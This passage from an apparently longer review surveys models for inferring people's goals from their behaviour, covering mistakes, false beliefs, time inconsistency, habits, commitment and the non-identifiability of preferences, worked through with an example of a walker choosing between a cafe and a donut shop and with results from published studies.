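SIPS can represent people who search too little when planning, but not someone who plans to pick up one block and picks up its neighbour. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of mistake. At each step, there is a small probability that the person's goal changes to a similar but wrong one, or changes back if it was already wrong. For example, someone spelling "fiery" might have "firey" in mind for a while. There is also a small probability that the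 person takes a random action instead of the planned one.

The length of a detour helps to distinguish a slip from a failure to plan. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, the step could easily have been a slip. If they get as far as the bus stop before turning back, they probably failed to plan.

The researchers showed people 16 sequences from each of two puzzles and paid them according to the probability they gave to the true goal. The full model's judgments correlated at 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people in Doors, Keys & Gems, and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in Block Words. For Doors, Keys & Gems, they left mistaken goals out of the model because the goals were too simple to confuse.

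In one Block Words sequence, the player wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". People concluded that the goal was "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely, because "paer" is fewer moves from "reap" than from "pear". An assistant that relied on the Boltzmann model would have helped the player spell the wrong word.

The full model was not the best for every kind of mistake. When the player in Doors, Keys & Gems took a few false steps and corrected them, models with only action errors fitted the human judgments slightly better. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model did well even on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is because the player could undo each mistake in one or two actions, so random missteps explained the behaviour well enough. The full model is most useful when mistakes are long or irreversible.

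The researchers also asked participants whether the player had made a mistake. When there was one, 81 percent noticed it in Doors, Keys & Gems and 70 percent in Block Words. But in Block Words, people correctly identified action mistakes only 20 percent of the time. People can apparently infer a goal despite a mistake without being able to say what went wrong, so their explanations may be a poor standard for judging a model that has to identify the mistake.

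### False beliefs about what is there

All these models assume that the player and the observer know the same map. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch at one of three food trucks: Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has two parking spots, and he can see the Korean truck in the nearer one. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appeared in the scene.

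The model makes this inference by considering beliefs and desires together. For a single action a, the formula is

P(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(v | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

Here s is the situation, v is what the student can see in it, b₀ and b₁ are his beliefs before and after he looks, and d is how much he likes each truck. The right-hand side, read from the end, gives the observer's steps. The observer starts with a prior over beliefs, desires and situations, works out what the student would see, updates the student's beliefs, and calculates how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to take the action. The last step applies the Boltzmann rule to what the student expects instead of what is actually there.

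The same method explains why Alice might pass the nearer donut shop. Suppose one donut-lover in six believes that it is closed. Donut-lovers with this belief walk past with probability 0.95, and the rest with probability 0.05. A donut-lover of unknown beliefs then walks past with probability 0.2, the invented figure from the first example of Alice's walk. If Alice wants a donut, seeing her pass the nearer shop raises the probability that she believes it is closed from 0.17 to 0.79.

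Baker and colleagues compared the model with the average ratings of 16 people on 73 scenarios. They also tried three simpler models: one in which the student knows where all the trucks are, one in which walking costs nothing, and a set of rules based only on the direction of movement. The correlations with human ratings were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint beliefs and desires | 0.91 | 0.78 |
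| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

An observer who ignores false beliefs also misjudges desires, because the student's trip round the building makes little sense if the observer assumes he already knew what was there. The movement rules matched people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model did, which weakens the case that people need to reason about planning to judge beliefs in these scenes. But the researchers got that match by fitting five weights to the belief ratings, and the predictions fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation within each.

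The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or turning back after looking, and the model predicted almost none of the differences in desire ratings within a type. The researchers also left out five scenarios that did not fit their assumption of a rational agent. In the model, the student can be wrong about the trucks, but he still plans sensibly given what he believes.

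If a regular customer goes up to a cafe door and turns away, a passer-by across the street can guess that the cafe is closed. A second experiment tested this kind of inference. People knew the walker's order of preference among three food carts but could not see which cart stood where. They watched the walker search and inferred the carts' positions. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, while none of the simpler models did better than 0.63.

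### False beliefs about how things work

A person can know where everything is and still misunderstand what their actions will do, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposes a way to infer this kind of misunderstanding. It assumes that people choose well given their own beliefs about how actions work, and looks for beliefs that would make the observed choices sensible.

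This requires several tasks for which the observer already knows the reward. If a player only ever tries to land a spacecraft between the same two flags, the observer can explain any button press by supposing that the player thinks every button takes the craft to the flags. With several tasks, the observer has to explain all the player's actions with the same set of beliefs, which rules out that explanation. The researchers also tried assuming that the player's beliefs were fairly close to the truth, which improved the results in simulations when the assumption was correct.

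Once the observer has learned the player's misunderstanding, the observer can use it to infer unknown rewards. In simulated navigation tasks, this worked much better than trying to learn both at the same time.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game with nine possible landing sites. The method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. For each button a player pressed, an assistance program computed where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, successful landings rose significantly and crashes fell significantly. Players' average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

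Reddy and colleagues point out that they couldn't check the inferred beliefs directly, because nobody knows exactly what a player believes about the game. The improvement in play is good indirect evidence, but it depended on knowing that the players were trying to land. We can't assume as safely what Alice is trying to do at lunchtime.

### Larger sets of goals and learned habits

SIPS and the models built on it choose from a short list of goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, had the program generate possible goals as it went along. In their version of Block Words, the target could be any English word of three to eight letters, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities depending on the blocks. The program guesses words from the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the moves.

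Suppose a player puts "i" on top of "nk", which suggests the word "pink". If the player then stacks "t" on top of "p", the first tower still matches the end of "pink", but a player who wanted "pink" would have no reason to cover the letter they needed next. A program that only completes words would still suggest "pink", while inverse planning would assign it a much lower probability.

A hundred people played, with 50 players for each of the 16 scenarios. The researchers measured the overlap between the program's guesses and the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and completing words without inverse planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two halves of the human group overlapped by only 0.44, so the combined method reached a good part of the overlap found between people, but its lead over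 the alternatives was small. The best match used only two particles. With so few guesses, the program tended to stick with an early wrong answer, as people do.

Inferring the goal was much harder without a short list of possible goals. The combined method gave the true word an average probability of only 0.15 to 0.18 over the course of the scenarios. An assistant working without such a list will probably be unsure for longer.

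A language model could suggest goals in a similar way outside word games. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to use such models for statistics about which subgoals go together. NIPE, the obstacle-course system, already used a language model to write part of the problem.

A different approach is to learn how people actually behave. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns one policy for each possible goal by imitating recorded journeys towards that goal. Given the start of a new journey, the program picks the goal whose policy matches it best. In the paper's example, someone always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, though an eastern route is just as short. If this person sets off east, an observer who knows only the map can't tell whether they are going to the store or to work, but an observer who knows the habit can conclude that they are going to work.

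The researchers simulated this situation on a small grid with two goals. They showed each method the first 20 to 40 percent of a journey and measured its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. All three versions of GRAIL scored 1. A method that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, roughly what guessing would achieve. The comparison favours GRAIL because it had learned from recordings of the same habit it was tested on, and the other method had no such recordings.

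Recordings of a person's habits are most useful when those habits can't be predicted from a map. In another test, the simulated walkers made needless turns on the spot. With six goals and 30 percent of the journey visible, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and the trial-and-error method scored 0.57. When walkers took the shortest route and there were only two or four goals, the trial-and-error method scored higher. With four goals and 30 percent of the journey visible, it scored 0.97 and GRAIL scored 0.95.

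GRAIL needs someone to label each recording with the person's goal, which is difficult when that person often fails to reach it. If the label is the place where the journey ended, Alice's lunch counts as an example of someone wanting a donut, and the program learns that people who want donuts set off towards the cafe. It would predict her next lunch better but might be wrong about what she was trying to do.

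In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that keeps beliefs and desires separate. They simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and have fixed preferences and fixed beliefs about which places are open. The simulation supplied the true preferences and beliefs for training. The network estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten past journeys and looks for false beliefs by comparing those journeys with five recent ones. It predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current path, so the researchers can edit an estimate and see how the prediction changes. When they marked a place as closed in a pedestrian's estimated beliefs, the predicted probability of going there fell, though they describe the effect as complex.

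The network predicted destinations better than networks that had learned only from the journeys. It did about as well as a network that had the same extra information but did not represent beliefs and desires separately, so separating them did little harm to its predictions. The researchers used Bayesian inverse planning as an approximate upper limit on performance. That method suits pedestrians who always take nearly the shortest path.

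Comparing old journeys with recent ones works here because a simulated pedestrian's preferences never change. If preferences could change, and Alice stopped going for a month to a cafe where she used to eat every week, she may think it has closed or she may no longer like the food. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that they can check the inferred beliefs only because the simulation records what the pedestrians actually believe. Neither their study nor the tests of GRAIL involved real people, so the studies of five puzzle players in 2020 and of twelve Lunar Lander players remain more direct evidence about human mistakes.

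### Checking a model before relying on it

Before using any of these models, a practitioner can check which mistakes it can represent. If a person makes a mistake that the model can't represent, fitting the model will produce a strange goal, a false belief or a low β instead.

| Model | Mistakes it can represent | What it is likely to misread |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with one goal | Independent missteps | Long detours and irreversible failures |
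| SIPS | Searching too little, a poor sense of distance | Stray actions, false beliefs |
| Alanqary and colleagues | Confused goals, short plans, stray actions | False beliefs |
| Baker and colleagues (2017) | Not knowing what is where, missteps | Failure to plan ahead |
| Reddy and colleagues | A lasting misunderstanding of what actions do | Beliefs that change with practice |
| GRAIL | Habits that appear in the recordings | New goals, changed surroundings |

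The next step is to test the model on actions not used to fit it. The clearest test uses journeys with a known goal, perhaps because the person announced it before setting off. The practitioner fits each model to some of these journeys, then records the probability it assigns to each action in the others before seeing that action. Each model's score is the product of these probabilities, or the sum of their logarithms, which is easier to calculate for long journeys.

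Suppose Alice says she is going to the cafe, then walks three steps north and two back towards the cash machine. With β = 1, the model with random missteps gives those five steps a probability of 0.0013. The model that allows forgetting gives them 0.087, about 66 times as much. Reducing β to zero, so that she walks at random, raises the random-misstep model's probability only to 0.031. If no value of β fits the steps well, the model is missing something other than noise.

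The pattern of surprising actions hints at what the model is missing. Isolated surprises in no particular place look like slips. Several steps the wrong way followed by a sharp turn suggest that the person forgot something or failed to look ahead. If the person turns just as a shop window comes into view, a false belief is more likely. A surprising action at the same corner on every journey could come from a habit, or from an errand missing from the model's list of goals.

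A practitioner should also check the probabilities the model assigns to goals. When it gives a destination a 90 percent probability, that destination should be correct on about nine journeys in ten. If it is correct on only six in ten, an assistant that waits for a 90 percent probability before acting will act on the wrong goal far more often than its designers intended.

Alice's surprising actions might all occur within a few steps of a donut shop, on streets she knows well, when she has cash and has already planned a sensible route to the cafe. None of the models in the table explains this pattern well.

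## Modelling the conflict between momentary choices and lasting goals

If Alice plans to eat at the cafe but buys a donut when she reaches the donut shop, without having learned anything new on the way, she is time-inconsistent. An observer who allows for this doesn't have to treat the donut as a random mistake or as proof that she wanted one all along. But there are several ways to model time inconsistency, and they lead to different conclusions about what she endorses.

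### Why a preference can reverse on the way

Most models of planning give less weight to a reward the longer a person has to wait for it. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its weight with every extra step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first few steps matter most. The model multiplies a reward that is d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 1 and delays in days, waiting from today until tomorrow halves a reward's weight, while waiting from day 30 to day 31 takes off only about 3 percent. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, this person switches to the $100.

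Evans and colleagues give each restaurant an immediate reward, received on arrival, and a delayed reward, received one step later. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the donut gives Alice 10 and then −10, and the cafe meal gives her −10 and then 20. She starts four steps from the donut shop and six from the cafe, with a discount rate of k = 1. At the start, the donut is worth 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33 and the cafe meal −10/7 + 20/8 = 1.07, so she sets out for the cafe. At the donut shop's door, the donut is worth 10/1 − 10/2 = 5 and the cafe meal −10/3 + 20/4 = 1.67, so she goes in.

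| Steps to the donut shop | Steps to the cafe | Value of the donut | Value of the cafe meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 5.00 | 1.67 |

Both meals become more attractive as Alice approaches, but the donut's value rises faster and exceeds the cafe meal's one step from the door. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal because each step forward would multiply both values by the same number, so the meal that was worth more at the start would still be worth more at the door.

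The calculation also explains why she passed the nearer branch. Suppose that branch is two steps down a side street, and she reaches the corner after one step. From there, a donut at the nearer branch is worth 0.83 and the cafe meal, now five steps away, is worth 1.19, so she walks on. The other branch tempts her because her route takes her right to its door.

### Foreseeing the reversal

What Alice does also depends on what she expects to do later. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, who expect to keep their present preferences, from sophisticated agents, who foresee how their preferences will change. Both follow the Boltzmann rule:

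P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here U is the reward function, and EU is the value of taking action a in state s when that state is d steps in the future. E is an average over the next state, s′, and over the action a′ that the person expects to take there. The only difference between the two agents is how they predict a′:

- a naive agent uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), as if the delay would still apply when the time comes;
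- a sophisticated agent uses P(a′ | s′, 0), the rule that will really apply.

If Alice is naive, she imagines the choice at the shop door using the values from the start of her walk, 0.33 for going in and 1.07 for walking past. With β = 1, and ignoring any errors after the door, she expects to walk past with probability 0.68. When she reaches the door, the values are 5 and 1.67, and the actual probability is 0.03.

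Beth, who is sophisticated, knows this from the outset. Suppose a detour would bring her to the cafe in eight steps without passing the shop. At the start, a cafe meal eight steps away is worth 0.89 to her, which is less than 1.07 but more than any donut, so she takes the detour.

If there were no detour, Beth would expect the direct route to end in a donut four steps away, worth 0.33. A donut at the nearer branch is three steps away and worth 0.50, so she would go straight there. Evans and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent may go straight to the nearest donut, or may walk directly to the cafe if she values it enough to be sure of resisting the donuts. An observer who saw Beth head for the nearest donut would probably infer that she prefers donuts, though she has the same reward function as Alice, who set out for the cafe.

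*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of how foresight can hide a goal completely. A person can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at any point before exercising (0). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before the purchase. After the purchase, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. The paper also considers a resolute person, who sticks to the original preferences and so buys the membership and exercises.

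All three people have the same reward function. The naive person's unused membership suggests that they once planned to exercise, but the sophisticated person behaves just like someone who sees no point in exercise. Skalse and Abate also prove that even unlimited observations of a hyperbolic planner generally don't determine the reward function well enough to predict what the same person would do with exponential discounting.

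### Inferring temptation from a few walks

To infer what a walker wants, Evans and colleagues put priors on the reward function, the walker's beliefs, k, β and the type of agent, which can be naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Each prior is uniform over a limited range. If Alice knows the area and the two donut shops are identical, the main explanations for her walk are that she makes a great many random errors or that she is naive.

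If Alice is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have resisted the donut. With everything else in the illustration held fixed, a naive planner would take Alice's walk if the cafe's delayed reward is between 17.5 and about 33. Below that range, she would turn off at the corner for the nearer branch. Beth's detour requires a reward between about 16 and 33. She would go to the nearer donut shop if the reward were lower, and could safely take the direct route if it were higher.

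Bayes' rule gives less support to an explanation that works only for a narrow range of parameter values, because most of the possible values would have led to a different walk. This is why the model in the second experiment rated temptation below false beliefs and a simple preference, as did the 31 people who wrote their own explanations of Alice's walk. Another 40 people explained Beth's walk. For each walk, people and the model agreed on which three of four types of explanation were the most plausible, but this is a fairly easy test because it only requires them to agree on the least plausible type.

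In the first experiment, 120 participants rated ready-made explanations from 1 to 3. Those who saw Beth's walk rated avoiding temptation highest, above explanations such as a liking for long walks. But these participants already had reason to think that Beth preferred the cafe and knew the area, so the experiment supports only the claim that people find temptation a natural explanation once they doubt the alternatives.

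In the third experiment, 50 people judged a walker's preference from three lunches. The walker chose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to get to the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and a higher probability when they lowered the prior probability of large random errors. Fifty-four percent of the participants thought that the walker preferred the cafe.

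This is modest evidence. Evans and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points around the 54 percent, but with 50 people that is only about one standard error. A 95 percent interval would run from about 40 to 68 percent. The split was 27 people for the cafe and 23 for the donut shop, which would not be surprising if everyone had guessed. It's also unclear how closely the two figures should match, because 0.59 is one observer's degree of confidence and 54 percent is a share of people, each of whom might have been very sure or hardly sure. The result does count against the idea that everyone picks whatever a person chose most often, since about half the participants did not.

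Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted reward function as the walker's true preferences. In the illustration, it gives the cafe a total of 10 and the donut 0, so the cafe is the lasting goal, and the preference at the shop door is a distortion caused by the donut's closeness. Alice's earlier, calmer preferences can also differ from the undiscounted ranking. Suppose there is a better restaurant 26 steps away, which gives −10 and then 25. Leaving aside the effort of walking, its undiscounted total is 15, the highest of the three. At the start, though, it is worth only 0.52 to Alice, so she would choose the cafe in advance. An observer who wanted to serve her endorsed goal would have to decide whether her impatience about a long walk is as much of a mistake as her impatience at the door.

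### Two systems and the cost of self-control

Under hyperbolic discounting, Alice has a different set of preferences at each moment, so someone has to decide which moment's preferences count. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) instead uses a dual-system model, in which a fast, automatic system and a slower, reflective one jointly produce behaviour. Each system has its own reward function, which stays the same over time.

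In his example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The fast system's reward, r₁, is 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale. The reflective system's reward, r₂, is −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. Overriding the fast system takes effort, and the control cost ψ sets how much. The person picks the action with the highest value of

V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ [r₁(a\*) − r₁(a)]

where a\* is the action with the highest fast reward, in this case eating the donut.

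Suppose the control cost ψ is 3. If the person is choosing a snack to eat now, the donut is worth −1 and the kale 1 − 3 = −2, so they choose the donut. If the snack is for tomorrow, each system discounts its own rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5 for the fast system and 0.9 for the reflective one, the donut is worth −0.9 and the kale 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6, so the person commits to kale if given the chance. They make this pair of choices whenever ψ is between 2 and 2 × 0.9/0.5 = 3.6. With a lower ψ they choose kale both times, and with a higher ψ they choose the donut both times.

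Peysakhovich concludes that anyone who wants to help a person with ψ = 3 needs to give them a way to settle today whether they will eat kale or donuts tomorrow. The person would not pay just to have kale available tomorrow alongside the donuts, because they would still eat a donut when tomorrow came.

The model can also represent a struggle that doesn't show in what a person eats. With ψ = 1.5, the person always chooses kale, but the kale is worth only 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when a donut is on offer, compared with 1 when there is no donut. In Evans and colleagues' model, by contrast, a temptation that a person resists does not make them worse off.

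On a walk, the effort of self-control depends on what the fast system takes for granted about later steps. Peysakhovich considers two possibilities, and uses "naive" and "sophisticated" for the fast system here rather than for the whole person. A naive fast system takes for granted that its own preferred plan will follow, so each step away from the donut counts as giving it up, even if the person was going to resist anyway. A sophisticated one takes the person's actual future choices into account. In the sophisticated case, the resulting policy maximises

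V₂ + ψ V₁

where V₁ and V₂ are the total discounted rewards of the two systems.

Peysakhovich simulated walkers with naive and sophisticated fast systems on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, using ψ = 5 and discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99. Both kinds of walker went around the donut to reach the kale when they started from a corner. The naive walker stayed well away from the donut, while the sophisticated walker passed one square from it. Walkers who started close to the donut ate it.

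He then generated 50 somewhat random walks from each starting square and applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a rational person with a single reward function. Although he gave the program the true discount factors, it inferred that both kinds of walker liked donuts, because a rational person who ate a donut whenever one was close would have to like them.

A designer who believed this might offer the person a donut instead of nothing. Peysakhovich concludes that such interventions can leave the person worse off. He didn't simulate one, but his model implies the harm. The person's value is 0 when no donut is offered. If one is offered, eating it gives −1 and resisting it gives −5, so the person eats it and is worse off by 1.

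His corrected algorithm estimates both reward functions together by searching for the pair that makes the whole set of walks most likely. For each guess, it computes the policy that a dual-system walker would follow and the probability of every observed step under that policy. The search is slow because each guess requires solving a new planning problem. Methods that only made small improvements to the current guess got stuck on poor answers.

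When the algorithm assumed the right kind of fast system, it correctly inferred that donuts were rewarding only to the fast system. When it assumed the wrong kind, the sophisticated version still ranked the rewards correctly on data from naive walkers, but the naive version made the same mistake as standard inverse reinforcement learning on data from sophisticated ones. All the walks were simulated from the dual-system model, so they show that the algorithm can recover the rewards when the model is right, but they aren't evidence that people work this way.

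In this model, the endorsed goal is the reward function of the reflective system. Peysakhovich says this explicitly, and counts it as an advantage of the model that, if we take the reflective system's reward as the true one, we can tell clearly whether an intervention helps or harms a person. The person's choices don't depend on that assumption. The term ψr₁(a\*) is the same for every action, so the person picks the action with the highest r₂(a) + ψr₁(a). Dividing by ψ gives r₁(a) + r₂(a)/ψ, which ranks the actions in the same order. With ψ = 3, this could describe someone whose real goal is to enjoy their food, but whose choices also give one-third weight to a diet they don't care about. Both descriptions predict that the person will choose a donut today and kale tomorrow, so preferring one of them requires a normative assumption. This is an instance of the general difficulty of separating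 a planner from a reward function.

### Habits that outlast their goals

Alice might also go into the donut shop because she always does. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a habit as a stored value for an action, learned from the rewards the action has brought. A person acting from habit relies on this value instead of planning, which would mean working out what the action will lead to now. Acting from habit is quick and usually works well, but the person may not respond to a change until they have experienced its effects.

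Suppose the stored value is a simple average of past rewards, and Alice has eaten 20 donuts that gave her 5 each. Then her tastes change, and each new donut gives her −5. If she plans, she stops as soon as she knows her tastes have changed. If she acts from habit, it takes 20 bad donuts to bring the average down to zero. If she had eaten only two good ones, two bad ones would be enough.

Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment with rats that shows the effect of repetition. The rats learned to press a lever for food, and the researcher then paired the food with illness while the lever was absent. When the lever returned, rats with moderate training stopped pressing it, but those with extensive training continued. People behave similarly on familiar routes. Gershman and colleagues cite a virtual maze study in which most participants who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half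 of the shortcuts that later became available.

Gershman and colleagues tested whether observers allow for habit. They showed 264 people a map of a route that someone had taken between work and home either twice or eight times, and then opened a shortcut. Only 6 percent of observers expected the person to keep to the old route after two trips, and 14 percent after eight. When observers learned that the person had ignored the shortcut, 43 percent mentioned habit or something like it in explaining the choice after two trips, and 57 percent after eight.

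Observers seem to take habits into account only when reminded of them. In a follow-up, 51 people answered a question that mentioned habits. The more often the person had taken the old route, the higher the probability they gave it, though this levelled off at around one half after many repetitions. Another 33 people answered the same question with no mention of habits, and the number of repetitions had no significant effect on their answers.

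People were more willing to infer a habit when the action was simple. In another scenario, a new employee has to turn an office doorknob clockwise, or the door will jam. He knows this but turns it the other way. When his doorknobs at home turned counter-clockwise, 32 of 41 people attributed the mistake to habit. Only 9 did when his doorknobs at home turned clockwise, and most people called it an accident instead. Observers also expected the wrong turn more often when he was in a hurry or thinking about a meeting, two conditions that other research links to habitual behaviour.

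These experiments measure how people explain behaviour, not how often habits cause it. Gershman and colleagues suspect that observers overestimate how much others plan, though they say they can't determine this from their data.

The habit model predicts that a person will repeat an old action after their goal or surroundings have changed, especially if they have done it many times or are hurried or distracted. The endorsed goal is most naturally the one the person would plan for now, such as reaching the office without jamming the door, because the stored value only records what used to work. But people can endorse their habits too. Someone who always gives up their bus seat to those who need it more, without deliberating, may be glad to have that habit.

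### Keeping to a goal once chosen

People can also stick to a plan after it stops making sense. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, studied this with a game in which players steer a hungry figure to either of two equally desirable restaurants in as few steps as possible. Sometimes the figure drifts off course, apparently at random. In the last round, however, the game was programmed to wait until a player made a move that favoured one restaurant, then immediately push the figure back so that the other was closer.

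Of the 50 players, 35 carried on to the restaurant they had first chosen, though it was now further away. None of 50 runs of a Boltzmann-rational model did so. The players had no reason to prefer either restaurant and earned a bonus for being efficient, so they were apparently committed to an initially arbitrary choice. An observer who assumed that players compare both restaurants afresh at each step would instead conclude that most of them strongly preferred the one they had started towards.

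Cheng and colleagues also found that players limit their own options. In a second experiment, 20 people came to a crossroads with two equally short paths, one that led to only one restaurant and one that kept both restaurants within reach. When the crossroads was four steps from the start, players took the path to a single restaurant 86 percent of the time. The researchers repeated this with 61 people online. Those who had one path of each kind chose the path to a single restaurant 64 percent of the time when the crossroads was four steps from the start, but only 34 percent of the time when it was right at the start. Players seemed to want to keep their options open until they had had time to settle on a goal. When the researchers moved the restaurants slightly, so that either path kept both restaurants within reach, players favoured neither path.

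This makes a route like Beth's harder to interpret. If people close off options even when neither restaurant is a temptation, then avoiding a street is not by itself a sign that someone is struggling to resist donuts. The extra distance Beth walked is better evidence, because Cheng and colleagues' players gave up an option without having to go any further.

Commitment can even extend to a goal that a person hasn't started pursuing. In a third experiment, 20 players collected dots from a screen that always showed two, with a new dot appearing each time they reached one. They tended to go for the older dot, even when the new one was equally close. When the older dot was five steps further away than the new one, they still chose it in 17 percent of trials, but they chose the new dot in only 4 percent of trials when it was five steps further away. So commitment makes people favour an older goal,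 but they still take into account the effort of reaching it.

An earlier paper, *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), offers a model of how a person settles on a goal. At first the person plans with the average of the two rewards, (r_A + r_B)/2. Meanwhile they watch their own actions as an outside observer would, and use inverse planning to calculate the probability that they are heading for A or for B. Once those two probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the person picks one of the goals, with a chance equal to its probability. From then on they ignore the other goal and plan with

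r = r_goal + α × P(s′ | goal) / Σ_g P(s′ | g)

The fraction is large when someone pursuing the chosen goal would be likely to enter the next state, s′, and someone pursuing the other goal would not. A person with a high α therefore prefers moves that make their goal obvious, as if someone were watching.

The researchers fitted the threshold (0.08) and α (5.5) to choices at five different distances from the crossroads, and the model's predictions correlated with those choices at 0.98. A close fit is not very surprising with two adjustable parameters and five data points. The model's behaviour after a deliberate push is a better test. With the same settings, it kept to its original restaurant in 90 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent of the human players. The model can't explain why the later online players preferred the open path at the start, because before committing it is equally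 likely to take either of two paths of equal length.

The commitment model predicts that a person will keep pursuing a goal after a setback and favour routes that rule out the alternatives. It assumes that the goal a person has settled on guides their actions, but this doesn't show that the person endorses the goal. Frankfurt's decisive commitment is to a desire that a person wants to act on. A player who happens to move towards one of two identical restaurants hasn't made that kind of commitment, and someone who had settled on the donut shop would presumably be just as persistent in getting there.

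### Telling the explanations apart

A naive planner, a habitual customer and a plain donut-lover all go in when they reach the shop door, so an observer needs to see Alice in other situations to tell which she is. The table gives each model's predictions for two such situations. In the first, she has to order her lunch in the morning. In the second, she hears that the donuts have become awful, and then goes out for lunch as usual.

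| Explanation | Usual behaviour near the shop | Lunch ordered in the morning | After hearing that the donuts are awful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers donuts | Goes in | Donut | Goes elsewhere |
| Naive hyperbolic planner | Sets out for the cafe, then goes in | Cafe meal | Walks past |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic planner | Avoids the street | Cafe meal | Takes the direct route |
| Two systems, with ψ in the middle range | Goes in | Cafe meal | Walks past |
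| Habit | Goes in, especially when rushed | Cafe meal, if that is her current goal | Still goes in |
| Commitment to the cafe | Walks past | Cafe meal | Walks past |

What Alice orders in the morning distinguishes a preference for donuts from the other explanations, and her response to bad news about the donuts distinguishes temptation from habit. Commitment to the cafe doesn't fit her original walk, because if she had been committed she would have kept going.

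Neither situation distinguishes the naive hyperbolic planner from the dual-system one. Peysakhovich notes that two systems can produce discounting very similar to the hyperbolic curve, so more data of this kind may not help much. The choice of model can still change what an assistant should do. Suppose a donut gives Alice pleasure worth 10 and later harm worth 6, and her only other option is to eat nothing. If the hyperbolic planner's rewards are left undiscounted, the pleasure counts in full and the donut leaves her better off by 4. If the pleasure belongs only to the fast system and the harm to the reflective one, only the harm counts and the donut leaves her worse off by 6.

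## Checking what behaviour can and cannot establish

Watching Alice for longer could not settle whether a donut leaves her better off. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general, because for any reward function and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

### Any reward function fits any policy

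Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and so can learn nothing more from watching. The observer still has to split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

Any reward function fits Alice's behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns her actual policy. This is true even of a reward function that gives her 1 for getting rained on and 0 for everything else. The pairing is allowed because a planner, in this setting, is any rule that turns reward functions into policies.

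Armstrong and Mindermann describe three such pairs, which they call degenerate. Applied to Alice, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | Alice at the donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing, and goes in |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does at every step |
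| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each state, 0 for anything else | She always does what she most wants to avoid |

All three accounts correctly predict every lunch Alice will eat, but the first two imply that she never makes a mistake, while the third implies that she makes the worst possible mistake at every step.

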